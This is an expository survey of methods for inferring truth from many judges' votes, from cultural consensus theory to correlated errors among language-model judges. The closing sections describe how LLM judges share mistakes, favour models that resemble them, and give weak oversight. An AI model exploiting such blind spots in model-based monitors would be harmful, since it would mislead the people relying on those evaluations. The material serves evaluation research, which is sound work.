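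If the couplings differ between classes, the products x_i x_j remain and the best rule is *quadratic*. Both the answer the judges agree on and how strongly they agree are then evidence about the label. Balasubramanian and colleagues show how much this can matter with a model in which every pair of judges has the same coupling. In their first theorem, each judge votes yes half the time in both classes. On negative items the votes split about evenly, but on positive items a large majority forms, as often for no as for yes. The votes are useless to a rule based on individual accuracies, however many judges there are. But if a rule answers "positive" whenever the vote is lopsided, its error rate approaches zero as the panel grows.

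Their second theorem shows that a gap can remain even when every judge is better than chance. Suppose half of the items are positive, and the panel is large:

| Type of item | Share of all items | Judges who vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 50% | 30% |
| Positive, judges mostly right | 40% | 93% |
| Positive, judges mostly wrong | 10% | 7% |

Each judge is right on 70% of negative items and about 76% of positive ones. An independence-based rule treats a 7% yes vote as overwhelming evidence that an item is negative, so it gets 10% of all items wrong no matter how many judges vote. Real negatives get far more yes votes than that, so the best rule labels these items positive, and its error rate again approaches zero. In general, the independence-based rule's error rate approaches π(1 − p), where π is the share of positive items and p is the probability that the judges settle on the correct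 answer for a positive item.

Both theorems assume that the parameters are known. Without labels, the researcher in this example sees only three clusters of items, in which 7%, 30% and 93% of the votes are yes. The 7% cluster could be positives that fool the judges, or negatives that are especially easy to recognise. In the second case, the independence-based rule is right and the quadratic rule is wrong. Both explanations fit the votes equally well. Fitting an Ising model with equal couplings would select the first explanation, but only because its formula can't put the 7% and 30% clusters in the same class.

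A model with different couplings in each class also has many parameters to estimate. Six judges give 43 unknowns and 63 free frequencies, while four judges give 21 unknowns and only 15 free frequencies. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that a weak hidden factor shared by several judges produces almost the same votes as a set of couplings between them. The true label is itself a shared factor, so if the judges follow it only weakly, its influence is hard to distinguish from that of the couplings using votes alone.

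They fit the model with expectation–maximization. The full likelihood is expensive to compute, so they replace it with the probability of each judge's vote given the other votes and the class. Six language models judged whether passages were relevant to a question, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were correct. The table gives the percentage of correct labels:

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
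|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80 | 69 | 60 |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82 | 72 | 61 |
| Ising model, same couplings in both classes | 88 | 77 | 64 |
| Ising model, different couplings | 90 | 79 | 68 |

On relevance and toxicity, most of the improvement came from allowing couplings, and letting them differ between classes added two points on each. On summaries, the two steps contributed about equally. These results suggest that the fitted latent variable was close to the truth on all three tasks, but Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open when the learned parameters will lead to the right rule. They also tuned the method's settings by hand "for best performance". If they judged performance by accuracy on labelled items, the labels contributed to these gains.

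## Does agreement recover the truth or what a group believes?

When doctors all follow one fallible textbook, every method recovers the textbook's answers instead of the truth. An anthropologist who wants to know what these doctors believe would consider that a success. Romney and colleagues introduced *cultural consensus theory* in 1986 for ethnographers who know neither the answers to their questions nor which informants know them. The theory estimates both from the informants' agreement.

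The idea came partly from fieldwork by the anthropologist James Boster, who led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. Those who agreed most with the others were also the most likely to repeat their own answers in a second test, so Boster took agreement as a sign of knowledge.

The theory makes three assumptions:

- A single answer key applies to all the informants.
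- Given that key, each informant answers independently of the others.
- Each informant is equally likely to know the answer to every question, so no question is harder than another.

The second is conditional independence, with the group's answer key in place of the true label.

### From matching answers to an answer key

Suppose each question has L possible answers (the K classes of earlier sections). Informant i knows the answer with probability D_i, the informant's *competence*, and otherwise picks one of the L options at random. The probability of a correct answer is then

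p_i = D_i + (1 − D_i)/L

so an informant with a competence of 0.7 gets 76% of five-option questions right.

Two informants who both know the answer always match, which happens with probability D_i D_j. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a random guess matches the other's answer with probability 1/L. If s_ij is the share of questions on which they match, then

s_ij = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j)/L

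and solving for the product gives

D_i D_j = (L · s_ij − 1)/(L − 1)

The right-hand side is the match rate corrected for guessing. For true–false questions it equals 2s_ij − 1, which is m_ij in the one-coin model. The first formula becomes p_i = (1 + D_i)/2, so D_i = 2p_i − 1 = a_i. Competence on true–false questions is therefore the same as skill, except that it can't be negative in the theory.

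Three informants are enough to solve for the competences, as in the triplet formula. With more than three, Romney and colleagues use a form of factor analysis to find the competences that best fit all the pairs by least squares. They then apply Bayes' rule to each question, treating all the options as equally likely beforehand. On a true–false question, the answer of an informant with competence D_i gets the weight log((1 + D_i)/(1 − D_i)), which equals log(p_i/(1 − p_i)). If informants with competences of 0.8 and 0.2 both answer "true", the probability that the key says "true" is 93%. If the second answers "false" instead, it is 86%.

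This derivation assumes that people who don't know an answer guess "true" and "false" equally often. Two informants who know nothing and always guess "true" would match on every question and appear perfectly competent. Covariances avoid this mistake because they remove each informant's constant bias towards one answer, as they do with medical tests.

Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder (2014) add a "don't know" option in *An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes*. In their model, someone who doesn't know the answer guesses with a certain probability and otherwise responds "don't know". They cite research showing that women and men differ in their willingness to guess, which can look like a difference in knowledge in ordinary test scores.

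### Tests with known answers

Romney and colleagues first tested the method on questions with known answers. They gave 41 students 40 true–false statements, such as "The capital of Hungary is Budapest", and estimated each student's competence only from how often the students' answers matched. These estimates correlated at 0.93 with competences calculated from the real answer key, and the inferred answers were right for 39 of the 40 statements. In two multiple-choice university exams, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.89.

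They also picked two strong students and two weak ones and repeated the analysis with only these four:

| Student | Competence from matches among the four | From matches among all 41 | From the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The four students' answers were enough to get 37 of the 40 questions right. On ten questions they split two against two, so a majority vote would have given no answer, but the weighted vote got seven of these right. The competence estimates are less reliable than they appear in the table. Applying the triplet formula to student B's match rates gives a competence of 0.99 with students A and C, but 0.48 with C and D. Forty questions are too few to measure each pair's match rate precisely, and the least-squares fit depends mostly on the largest values.

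Pooling all 41 students' answers produced one mistake, on a question about the film *Spartacus*. Kirk Douglas played the title role, but most students accepted the statement that an actor named Burton did. The model gave the wrong answer a probability close to 1, and nothing in the agreement rates set this question apart from the other 39. Scoring students against the inferred key also adds 0.05 to the competence of each student who made the mistake. Romney and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why average competence was 0.54 when estimated from matches between students' answers and 0.49 when calculated from the real key.

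The students' shared answers in these tests were nearly always true because the questions covered well-documented facts and course material. The high correlations therefore show that the method can find a shared answer key, but not how often a community's shared answers are true on other subjects.

### How many informants does an ethnographer need?

If all informants are equally competent, we can calculate how many the model needs. The table gives Romney and colleagues' figures for settling at least 95% of true–false questions at a chosen level of confidence:

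| Confidence in each answer | Competence 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 23 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 29 | 17 | 10 | 8 |

Nine informants with a competence of 0.7 are each right 85% of the time. Each vote multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15 = 5.7, so a lead of three votes gives odds of about 180 to 1, which is above 99% confidence. The correct answer gets at least that lead if six or more of the nine are right, which happens 96.6% of the time.

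These numbers are far smaller than the 300 to 1,000 people that textbooks on psychological testing recommend. Romney and colleagues justify them by their strict assumptions and the high agreement they expect on cultural matters. But the calculation treats the competences as known, while an ethnographer with nine informants has to estimate them from the same answers.

Their study of disease beliefs in Guatemala shows that the model's confidence can be too high when some questions are harder than others. Twenty-four residents of a town classified 27 diseases as contagious or not. Their average competence was 0.82, and the model classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. Yet ten of the 24 said tonsillitis is not contagious. People with a competence of 0.82 are right 91% of the time, so if all diseases were equally easy, ten or more would be wrong about a given disease only about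 once in 50,000 cases. But the model turns a lead of four votes into odds of about 10,000 to 1. The residents evidently found tonsillitis harder to classify than measles, which all 24 called contagious, so the model's confidence about tonsillitis is too high.

In Romney and colleagues' simulations, the method worked despite fairly large differences in question difficulty. They still advise against relying heavily on the inferred answer to any single question.

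### What does the eigenvalue rule detect?

If all the informants share one answer key, the matrix of corrected match rates has rank one apart from sampling error, so its first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Researchers usually require it to be at least three times the second. *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (Aunger, 1999) lists two further criteria: average competence should be reasonably high, and nobody should have a negative score.

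The Guatemalan informants' answers about contagion showed a clear consensus, with the first two factors accounting for 69% and 8% of the variance. Their answers about which diseases need "hot" or "cold" medicines, a traditional distinction in Latin America, did not show one. The first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people who answered these questions had negative scores. The other 12 showed no consensus either when those 11 were removed. Romney and colleagues conclude that the informants share no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines, although earlier writers had often assumed that such beliefs were part of the culture.

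The rule is meant to detect a second answer key. In *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) prove that the correlation between two informants' answers is the product of each one's correlation with their own group's key and the correlation between the two keys. So if 20 equally competent informants belong to two groups of ten with unrelated keys, the first two eigenvalues are equal, ignoring sampling error, and the data clearly fail the test.

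The eigenvalues can have a ratio of three to one even when there are two answer keys. If the groups have 15 and 5 members, the ratio is 15 to 5, which just passes. The five then get competence scores of about zero, so they look ignorant even though they know their own group's answers perfectly well. The ratio is also three to one if two groups of ten have keys with a correlation of 0.5, for example because they agree on three quarters of the true–false questions. Everyone then looks fairly competent, but the model gives only one answer to each disputed question when there are really two. Anders and colleagues warn that eigenvalues can fail to reveal a group that is small or whose key closely resembles the main one.

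Researchers don't apply the threshold consistently. Aunger points to a published study that claimed consensus with eigenvalue ratios of around 2.5 and an average competence below 0.54. The general-knowledge test had a ratio of more than five and an average of 0.54, but Romney and colleagues were reluctant to call it a cultural pattern. Aunger suspects this was because they didn't see general knowledge as a natural domain, a judgement that doesn't come from the eigenvalues.

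The doctors with the same textbook have a single answer key, so they would pass the eigenvalue rule, just as they pass the product check. Oravecz and colleagues trace the product check to the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence.

### Several answer keys

Anders and Batchelder extended the true–false model to several groups in 2012. Each informant belongs to one group, and the model estimates both the memberships and each group's answer key. The 2014 model does the same for ratings on a continuous scale. It also allows questions to differ in difficulty and informants to favour one end of the scale or avoid the extremes. To choose the number of groups, the researchers simulate data from each fitted model and check whether the eigenvalues resemble those of the real data.

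The researchers tried this on 66 people who rated how important 30 habits are for good health. The eigenvalues at first suggested two groups, but the researchers settled on three. The largest, with 39 members, placed little importance on avoiding genetically modified food. The other two groups, with 14 and 13 members, both thought it much more important, but the group of 14 opposed animal products while the group of 13 favoured them. The three groups' answer keys had correlations of 0.56 to 0.68, so the groups agreed on a good deal.

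The evidence for a third group is weak, and much weaker than the evidence for more than one group. On a standard measure of fit that penalises complexity, where lower is better, the chosen three-group model scored 8,996, a two-group version scored 9,001 and a single-group version scored 9,044. The two-group version also failed a check on how much the answers varied from question to question, which is some evidence for the third group.

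These models treat each question separately, so they can't predict a group's answer to a question that nobody has answered. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) addresses this with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a pretrained neural network uses to represent a word, sentence or image. For each group, the paper's model learns weights that turn an item's embedding into the group's answer. If a group considers kale and spinach healthy, for example, the model can infer the group's probable opinion of chard. The model also estimates the number of groups, so the researcher doesn't have to choose it.

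The researchers fitted the model to 40 sets of ratings, mostly first impressions of faces, but also opinions about leaders, jokes, risks and healthy food. The best fit had about five groups on average, and never just one. On items they had held back, the version with several groups explained 41% of the variation in ratings, compared with 33% for the version with one.

But the number of groups is not always meaningful. The model divided people who rated jokes into 12 groups, yet it explained 27% of the variation in their ratings of new jokes, the same as with one group. It also divided nutrition experts into two groups without improving its predictions. Gürkan and Suchow excluded datasets on fully objective questions, so their results don't show that people also divide into groups over those.

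Another extension, Kloft's *The interval truth model* (2024), represents the consensus answer as a range of values, which suits questions such as what probabilities people mean by "likely".

### Correct according to whom?

In cultural consensus theory, an answer is "correct" if it matches the group's answer key. Oravecz and colleagues state that their method finds the social consensus whether or not it is true, and they treat the results as shared opinions, not facts about the world. When applied to survey questions about science, the method can reveal what they call "counter-knowledge", false beliefs that people hold in common. An ordinary test score would record only a lack of knowledge.

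For some questions, the group's answer is the truth. A plant's Aguaruna name is whatever the Aguaruna call it. Gürkan and Suchow describe such truths as *intersubjective* and give the example of who a group's leader is.

In Romney and colleagues' Guatemalan data, 17 of the 24 informants classified polio as not contagious. If we assume everyone has the average competence of 0.82, the odds under the model are about 11 billion to 1 that this is the group's belief. But polio is a contagious viral infection. The inferred answer may be useful to a health worker planning a vaccination campaign, who needs to know what people think, but it would be dangerous as medical advice.

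This distinction is easy to overlook because researchers also use these models to look for facts. Oravecz and colleagues mention applying them to eyewitness testimony, where the aim is to find out what happened. If several witnesses have seen the same misleading news report, the model could give them all high competence scores because their accounts agree.

Aunger doubts that the method reliably finds even a group's beliefs. He analysed interviews about food avoidances with 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He then varied the analysis in ways he thought could easily arise in fieldwork, such as leaving out the youngest informants, changing the set of questions or coding the answers differently. Each variation produced a significantly different set of consensus answers. A person's competence score also depended on whom he grouped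 them with. High scorers were not more intelligent, better educated or more central in their social networks, unlike those in some earlier studies.

Some of this instability is less damaging to the method than it seems. Aunger reports that random samples from one ethnic group differed almost as much as samples from different groups. The method could be unreliable, but the same result would occur if the ethnic groups avoid much the same foods. Aunger acknowledges that his resampling and recoding broke the unwritten rules of consensus analysis, which his referees considered a major point of contention. He replies that the method itself gives no reason to prefer one reasonable sample or coding scheme over another.

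A second objection is that agreement is a poor guide to whether a belief is part of a culture. Ideas about hot and cold foods go back to Hippocrates and have spread for centuries, but communities that hold them often disagree about particular foods. Americans have no such tradition, yet in one study they agreed about which foods are "hot" or "cold" as much as people who have one. They probably relied on spiciness or usual serving temperature. Groups from very different cultures can also classify animals in similar ways, which Aunger attributes to the way all humans perceive living things. A strong first factor shows that the answers share a source, but that source could be teaching, ordinary perception or the facts.

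Aunger would therefore call a belief cultural if people learned it from others, no matter how many people hold it, and would study how beliefs spread instead of looking for one representative set. Romney and his co-authors took almost the opposite view in a 1996 paper that Aunger quotes, arguing that a group's pooled answers are a better estimate of what is in a person's mind than that person's own answers, because pooling removes so much random error. This is reasonable if people's answers differ only because of slips and guesses, but pooling also removes real differences in belief.

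The models with several answer keys partly address Aunger's criticism by treating some disagreement as a difference in belief instead of a lack of competence. But they still reduce a community to a few keys, so a person with an unusual combination of beliefs has to be placed in one group and will look less competent as a result.

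## What extra information can separate truth from a shared error?

Cultural consensus theory recovers what a group believes. To find out whether the doctors' textbook is right, a researcher needs information besides the votes, and each kind of information requires a different assumption.

### Item features

Patients' records often contain more than the doctors' votes, such as a scan or a blood test. Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023), in *Deep Learning from Crowdsourced Labels*, use such features in place of independence. Let f(x) be the list of probabilities that an item with features x belongs to each class, and A_i annotator i's confusion matrix turned on its side. The probabilities of the annotator's possible answers are then

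A_i f(x)

A neural network estimates f, and training adjusts the network and the confusion matrices together to fit the votes.

The formula describes each annotator separately, so it applies however often two of them make the same mistake. Suppose the doctors relied only on laboratory reports instead of the textbook, with the same error rates as before, and the laboratory made its mistakes by mixing up blood samples at random. The Dawid–Skene model would still put the doctors' accuracy at 90%. But among patients whose scans prove they are ill, the doctors would call only 66% ill, which is their real accuracy.

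These patients are *anchor points*, items whose features make their class certain. At an anchor point for class k, A_i f(x) is column k of A_i. Researchers who train classifiers on noisy labels often assume that anchor points exist, because they can then recover the noise transition matrix even when each item has only one label.

The researcher doesn't have to know which items are anchor points. If an annotator is right 80% of the time in both classes, the probability of an "ill" vote ranges from 20% for patients certain to be healthy to 80% for those certain to be ill, so the two extremes give the accuracy. But if the scans never make a diagnosis more than 90% certain, the range is only 26% to 74%, and a researcher who takes the extremes for anchor points will estimate an accuracy of 74%.

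In general, (A_i Q)(Q⁻¹ f(x)) fits as well as A_i f(x) for many matrices Q, the same ambiguity as in a table of two annotators' answers. The paper's first theorem bounds the error if every class has a near-anchor point and a near-specialist, an annotator who recognises almost every item of the class and almost never gives that class's label to other items. Another theorem, for unlimited data, requires only that the items be sufficiently scattered and that the annotators' confusion matrices together have full rank. Among the solutions that fit best, the researcher then chooses the one with the most spread-out class probabilities. Neither theorem requires independent annotators.

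Both theorems assume that an annotator's error rates depend only on the true class, not on the features. Doctors who follow the textbook violate this assumption. Suppose its rule is to diagnose the disease in anyone with a fever, and the features include temperature. The doctors call 90% of feverish patients ill and 10% of the others, so the network learns to detect fever and the doctors again appear to be 90% accurate. If the features also include a perfect blood test that the textbook omits, the network won't use it, because it doesn't help predict the votes. A milder violation occurs when annotators do better on clear-cut items, because their accuracy at the anchor points is then higher than their accuracy overall.

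Ibrahim and colleagues tested the method on photographs that 59 online workers had sorted into eight classes. Their classifier was right on 85.9% of new images, compared with 79.6% for one trained on majority-vote labels and 78.3% for one trained on Dawid–Skene labels. On music clips, the corresponding figures were 67.1%, 63.4% and 64.7%, although an older method reached 69.0%. Some of the gain could come from pooling votes on similar items, so these results don't show how much shared error the method removed.

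### Predictions about other people's answers

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what share of others would answer yes. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people answered yes and expected almost everyone to agree. Those who answered no expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for yes was therefore higher than the actual share of yes votes, and the rule correctly picked no.

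An idealised example compares this question with whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes from common knowledge | 58% | 33% |
| Yes votes if yes is correct | 95% | 67% |
| Yes votes if no is correct | 67% | 17% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

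On both questions, two thirds of people vote yes with 67% confidence and one third vote no with 83% confidence, so only the predictions can distinguish the two cases. Prelec and colleagues prove more generally that votes and confidence are compatible with any answer being correct.

Their theorem for yes-or-no questions assumes that people apply Bayes' rule and know the first three rows of the table, but not which answer is correct. Each person's prediction of the correct answer's vote share is then a weighted average of its two possible values. The actual share is the larger value, so the average prediction underestimates it unless everyone votes for the correct answer.

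The theorem still needs a large group whose private evidence is independent given the correct answer. It allows for a shared belief only if people know how that belief affects the vote and some have evidence against it. The doctors have no such evidence. When the textbook rule gives "ill", 90% of them answer "ill". If they allow for slips in their predictions, those who answer "ill" expect 82% of the others to agree, and those who answer "healthy" expect only 18% to answer "ill". The average prediction is 76%, below the actual 90%, so "ill" is surprisingly popular even if the patient is healthy.

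Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items covering state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than the majority vote overall, 48% fewer on capitals and 14% fewer on trivia. An art professional had about a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 artwork was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals recognised this only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

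The trivia result was weaker, probably because people predicted a split between 40% and 60% on most questions. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurélien Baillon points out that if everyone predicts an even split, the rule is the same as a majority vote.

The rule did less well at forecasting. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked students to predict 216 American football games. The rule got 51.4% right and the majority vote 53.9%. Among students who scored in the top fifth on a football quiz, the rule was slightly ahead, at 60.2% against 59.0%, a difference of two or three games. On the 2018 US elections, it beat the majority among people who did well on a political quiz (82.7% against 79.6%) but lost among people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable (71.8% against 77.3%).

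The blog post *Surprising Popularity* argues that the rule could end up producing safe, standard answers, and that people who want true but contrarian answers need something closer to a prediction market. Prelec and colleagues reply, in effect, that markets need an outcome someone can eventually verify, while their rule also works on questions about history or law.

### Logical relations between labels

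Answers to different questions can contradict one another. A 2017 method by Platanios and colleagues uses such contradictions to estimate the accuracy of classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories. Suppose a phrase can't name both a city and an animal. If one classifier labels a phrase as a city and another labels it as an animal, at least one is wrong. If this happens on 8% of phrases, their error rates must add up to at least 8%, however their errors depend on each other.

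These constraints can also show which recovered class means "true". If seven categories are mutually exclusive, a phrase belongs to at most one of them. Reversing every label would put the phrase in at least six, violating the constraints.

The method converts the constraints into weighted rules and adds rules that connect each classifier's answers to its error rate and the true label. It then finds the labels and error rates that violate the rules least. Agreement still matters because the added rules amount to a weighted majority vote.

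Platanios and colleagues tested the method with six classifiers and about 554,000 noun phrases. The absolute errors in its estimated error rates, summed across the classifiers, came to 0.152 on a set of seven categories, compared with 0.229 for the best competing method. On a set of eleven categories, the totals were 0.180 and 0.291. The method's totals average about three percentage points per classifier. It also beat the competing methods on data without constraints, but by much less, so the constraints probably account for most of the gain.

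Constraints between labels help only if the errors violate them. If every classifier labels whales as fish and not as mammals, the answers are wrong but still satisfy the constraint that no animal is both.

### A random sample with trusted labels

An earlier section used a few trusted labels to decide which class means "true". A larger random sample can measure the shared errors themselves. If an event occurs on a share p̂ of n sampled items, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true frequency is

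p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Suppose a definitive test establishes the true diagnoses of 200 random patients, and one of the doctors who shared a textbook was right about 132 of them. The doctor's accuracy is between 59% and 73%, so the Dawid–Skene model's estimate of 90% is wrong.

The researcher can count the patients whom two doctors both misdiagnosed in the same way. If there are 50 in a sample of 200, the estimated share among all patients is between 19% and 31%. Independent doctors who were each wrong 34% of the time would both misdiagnose about 23 of the 200, and the fitted Dawid–Skene model predicts two. The interval is valid regardless of how the doctors' errors depend on each other, because each patient is counted once, according to whether both doctors made the same error.

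Detecting rare shared errors takes more labels. If a sample of n labeled items contains no shared errors, the 95% upper limit on their frequency is about 3/n. With 200 labels, that limit is about 1.5%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels.

An audit against trusted labels relies on the sample being random and the trusted labels being right. Checking only the patients on whom the doctors disagree would miss every unanimous mistake. If the expert who supplies the trusted labels learned from the same textbook as the doctors, the audit will count the textbook's errors as correct. Some tasks may have no objective answer to check against, and the 2024 survey by Ibrahim and colleagues gives medical diagnosis, sentiment and artistic evaluation as examples.

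### How many trusted labels can a judge replace?

Developers often have one language model judge another so that they need fewer trusted labels, but shared errors can distort the scores. Suppose a judge knows the right answer to 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions. Two newer models get all of these right and some of the others too, so one is right on 85% of the full set and the other on 95%. If the developer grades them against the judge's answers, the first model scores 95% and the second 85%, because the first shares more of the judge's mistakes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that on yes-or-no questions, grading this way always reverses the ranking of models that are right whenever the judge is right.

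A small random sample of trusted labels can correct the scores. Suppose the judge approves 80% of a model's 10,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 answers with trusted labels, it approves 81%, but only 72% are right. The judge overestimates accuracy by nine points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the model is 71%. This method, called *prediction-powered inference*, is unbiased whatever errors the judge and the model share. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate.

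Dorner and colleagues calculate how many labels the judge can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth about whether the model's answers are right. Even with unlimited verdicts, no unbiased method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than a factor of

1/(1 − ρ²)

The paper's main theorem covers judges whose verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

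Suppose the model's answers and the judge's verdicts are both right 90% of the time. The most useful judge of this kind rejects all of the model's wrong answers, which are 10% of the total, and an equal number of right ones, so only half of its rejections are correct. This gives ρ² = 0.44 and a factor of 1.8, so the developer needs about 556 trusted labels instead of 1,000.

A judge can agree with the truth most of the time without reducing the number of trusted labels a developer needs. For example, if a model is right 95% of the time and a judge approves a random 95% of its answers, the judge's verdicts are right 90.5% of the time. The judge's average score matches the model's accuracy, but the developer can't know this without trusted labels.

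In tests with models available in 2024, the possible saving was usually well below a factor of two. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the saving, but it stayed below a factor of two when the model being judged was better than the judge.

The limit applies to any cheap source of labels, including poorly instructed online workers. In the tests, dividing the items into groups before sampling rarely saved more than the limit allows. A larger saving is possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the most that prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of trusted labels rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 2/ε. A judge with half the model's error rate could therefore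 cut that number to a quarter at best.

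## How independent are the errors of different language models?

Developers who don't trust one language model as a judge often use a panel of models from different companies, hoping the models will make different mistakes. Researchers can check whether they do on benchmarks with answer keys, by measuring how often models get the same questions wrong and how often they then give the same wrong answer. The second measure is informative only when questions have more than two options, because otherwise models that are both wrong must agree.

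### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tests nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, MNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counts as correct. Kohli drew 1,000 items from MNLI and 1,000 from each of two similar datasets. On MNLI, the models got 28% to 36% of items wrong.

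Code each judge's result on an item as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, and let φ be the average correlation between two judges' results. If every result has variance v, the average over k judges has variance v[1 + (k − 1)φ]/k. The average over n independent judges would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

On MNLI, the correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Five judges are equivalent to 1.95, and no number of judges with this correlation can be equivalent to more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

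This formula measures how much averaging reduces random variation, not how often the majority is right. Kohli therefore also simulated independent judges with the same confusion matrices as the real ones, estimating the matrices separately for items with different levels of human agreement. The table compares the results, in percent except for the first row. SNLI is the same task as MNLI with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two chatbot answers.

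| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Majority vote if judges were independent | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |

The Dawid–Skene model did worse than the majority vote on MNLI and better only on AlphaNLI. Even weights based on the answer key raised MNLI accuracy by just 0.2 points. The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four datasets, although a developer would need an answer key to identify that judge.

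Labels can help more when models' errors differ in ways that a rule for combining their answers can use. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on yes-or-no prediction-market questions. Rules for combining these probabilities, trained on 160 questions with known outcomes, made better forecasts on 94 later questions than any single model did.

When all nine of Kohli's judges gave an MNLI item the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would be wrong about 0.02% of the time in such cases. All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. On about half of those 51, the usual mistake was to see a contradiction where most people saw none.

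Errors were almost as correlated between judges from different companies (0.39 on average) as between judges from the same company (about 0.44). The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

A positive φ can be consistent with the Dawid–Skene model, which assumes that judges' errors are independent within each class. If every judge finds contradictions harder than the other classes, their errors will still be correlated over the whole dataset. But Kohli also measured the correlation within each class, and the effective number of votes was still only between 1.85 and 2.40.

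A more serious limitation is that the answer key is a human majority. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the key's answer. The study counts a shared error when the judges notice something that most people missed, and a correct answer when judges and people have the same misconception. But the key can't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which doesn't use these human votes.

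Kohli estimates that a human panel would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but this comparison favours people. The simulated panel draws ten labels per item from the same pool of answers that determines the key, so a large human majority can't be wrong.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards:

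| | HELM | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 60% | 42% |

Two models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture, or were both more accurate. On HELM, the fitted regression predicts that two models from different companies will choose the same wrong answer 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate.

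Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of similarity in one measure, called CAPA:

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

The one-coin model gives the expected agreement for two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair. If both are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, they should agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 65% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is about 0.42. (The full version uses the probability that a model gives each option, not just its top choice.) For yes-or-no answers, CAPA is (m_12 − a_1 a_2)/(1 − a_1 a_2), so it measures how far a pair departs from the product rule behind the triplet formula. Computing CAPA requires the models' accuracies, and therefore an answer key.

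Across more than 100 models with publicly available weights, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable a model was, the more its mistakes resembled those of similarly capable models from other developers. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, but wrong answers in the benchmarks' keys could explain part of the trend. If 2% of a key's answers are wrong, two perfect models would appear to make the same mistakes, while two weak models would also make many unrelated ones. More accurate models may also fail mainly on questions with a tempting wrong option, in which case the similarity is real and voting can't correct the shared mistakes.

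When Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge free-form answers without an answer key, all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

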